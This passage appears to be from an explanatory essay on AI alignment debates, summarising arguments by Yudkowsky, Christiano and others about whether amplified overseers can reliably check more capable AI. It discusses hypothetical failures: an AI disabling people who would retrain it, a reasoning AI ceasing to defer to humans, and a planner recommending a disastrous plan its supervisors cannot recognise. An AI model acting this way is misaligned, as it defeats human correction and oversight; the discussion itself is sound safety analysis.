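Yudkowsky objects to how the assistants would be trained. He expects a network that learns from human labels to match them on most inputs but depart from them in odd ways on a few. Image classifiers already do this, and can be fooled by pictures that look ordinary to a person. He thinks a powerful AI will keep running into such cases, because any plan that achieves something difficult is unusual compared with a random one. If every assistant has such flaws, he sees no reason to expect a stack of them to be sound.

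Christiano replied that the AI would keep training on the unusual cases it produces, so its average performance should recover. He is more concerned about failures that nobody can correct afterwards, such as an AI disabling the people who would retrain it. He hopes to train models that stay well clear of such actions, even if that makes them too cautious. Another participant objected that if an AI is doing something as consequential as preventing a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of every decision it makes rather than a separate, easier part of the job.

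Yudkowsky also argues that deference is an unnatural thing to build into a mind. He compares a deferential AI to a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime but reasons well about everything else. Such a mind may be possible, but ordinary learning would constantly push it towards noticing that 51 is 3 times 17. Similarly, he expects an AI that becomes better at reasoning to stop deferring to people whose goals it doesn't share.

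Yudkowsky's objection to dividing up judgements bears most directly on assisted evaluation. He thinks much of what makes people intelligent never appears in words. A person who could reason aloud about the board game Go but couldn't learn from playing it would be missing part of her intelligence. An assistant that breaks a plan into spoken steps would have to include a step such as "develop an intuition for Go by playing", and nobody can tell by reading that step whether it is sound. He compares building a trustworthy AI out of small steps to building an aeroplane by tying birds together, and argues that if people knew which properties of the steps add up to an intelligent and trustworthy whole, they could build the AI directly.

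Human organisations are some evidence against this. A company can design an aeroplane that no employee fully understands, even though its engineers also have intuitions they can't put into words. But they test the parts and then fly the aeroplane. The manager can test the pump timetable in the same way. For plans she can't try out first, she would depend much more on being able to inspect the reasoning.

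Christiano and another participant discussed whether amplified overseers could reliably check the next AI. The participant pointed out that an overseer who performs well on average might still miss the flaws in the one AI that matters. Christiano answered that the overseer would test the current AI repeatedly, so even if 10% of the tests missed a flaw, the others could still find it. At that rate, five tests would all miss a flaw only once in 100,000 times if their failures were independent. But five tests are no better than one if they all miss the flaw for the same reason, and obfuscated arguments suggest that some flaws are hard for every overseer to find.

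In December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture put a related worry to Christiano. He imagined a planning AI supervised by people and a second AI, who together can evaluate plans up to a day ahead. The planner then learns to plan years ahead and recommends a disastrous plan, and its supervisors fail to recognise the danger. Christiano asked how the planner had acquired this ability and why the supervising AI hadn't acquired it too. In his design, the planner is rewarded for plans that people judge to be good with AI help, and the supervising AI for answers that they judge to be accurate. But the two are parts of the same network and see the same data, so whatever the network learns about the distant future should be available to both.

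This is a good answer to the idea that supervisors must fall behind. It would be weaker if a developer kept an old model as the supervisor while the planner improved. But a supervisor with access to knowledge may not use it. Christiano said his own research concerned cases where the planner implicitly understands a consequence but the supervisor's answers don't reflect it, as with the human simulator in the SmartVault.
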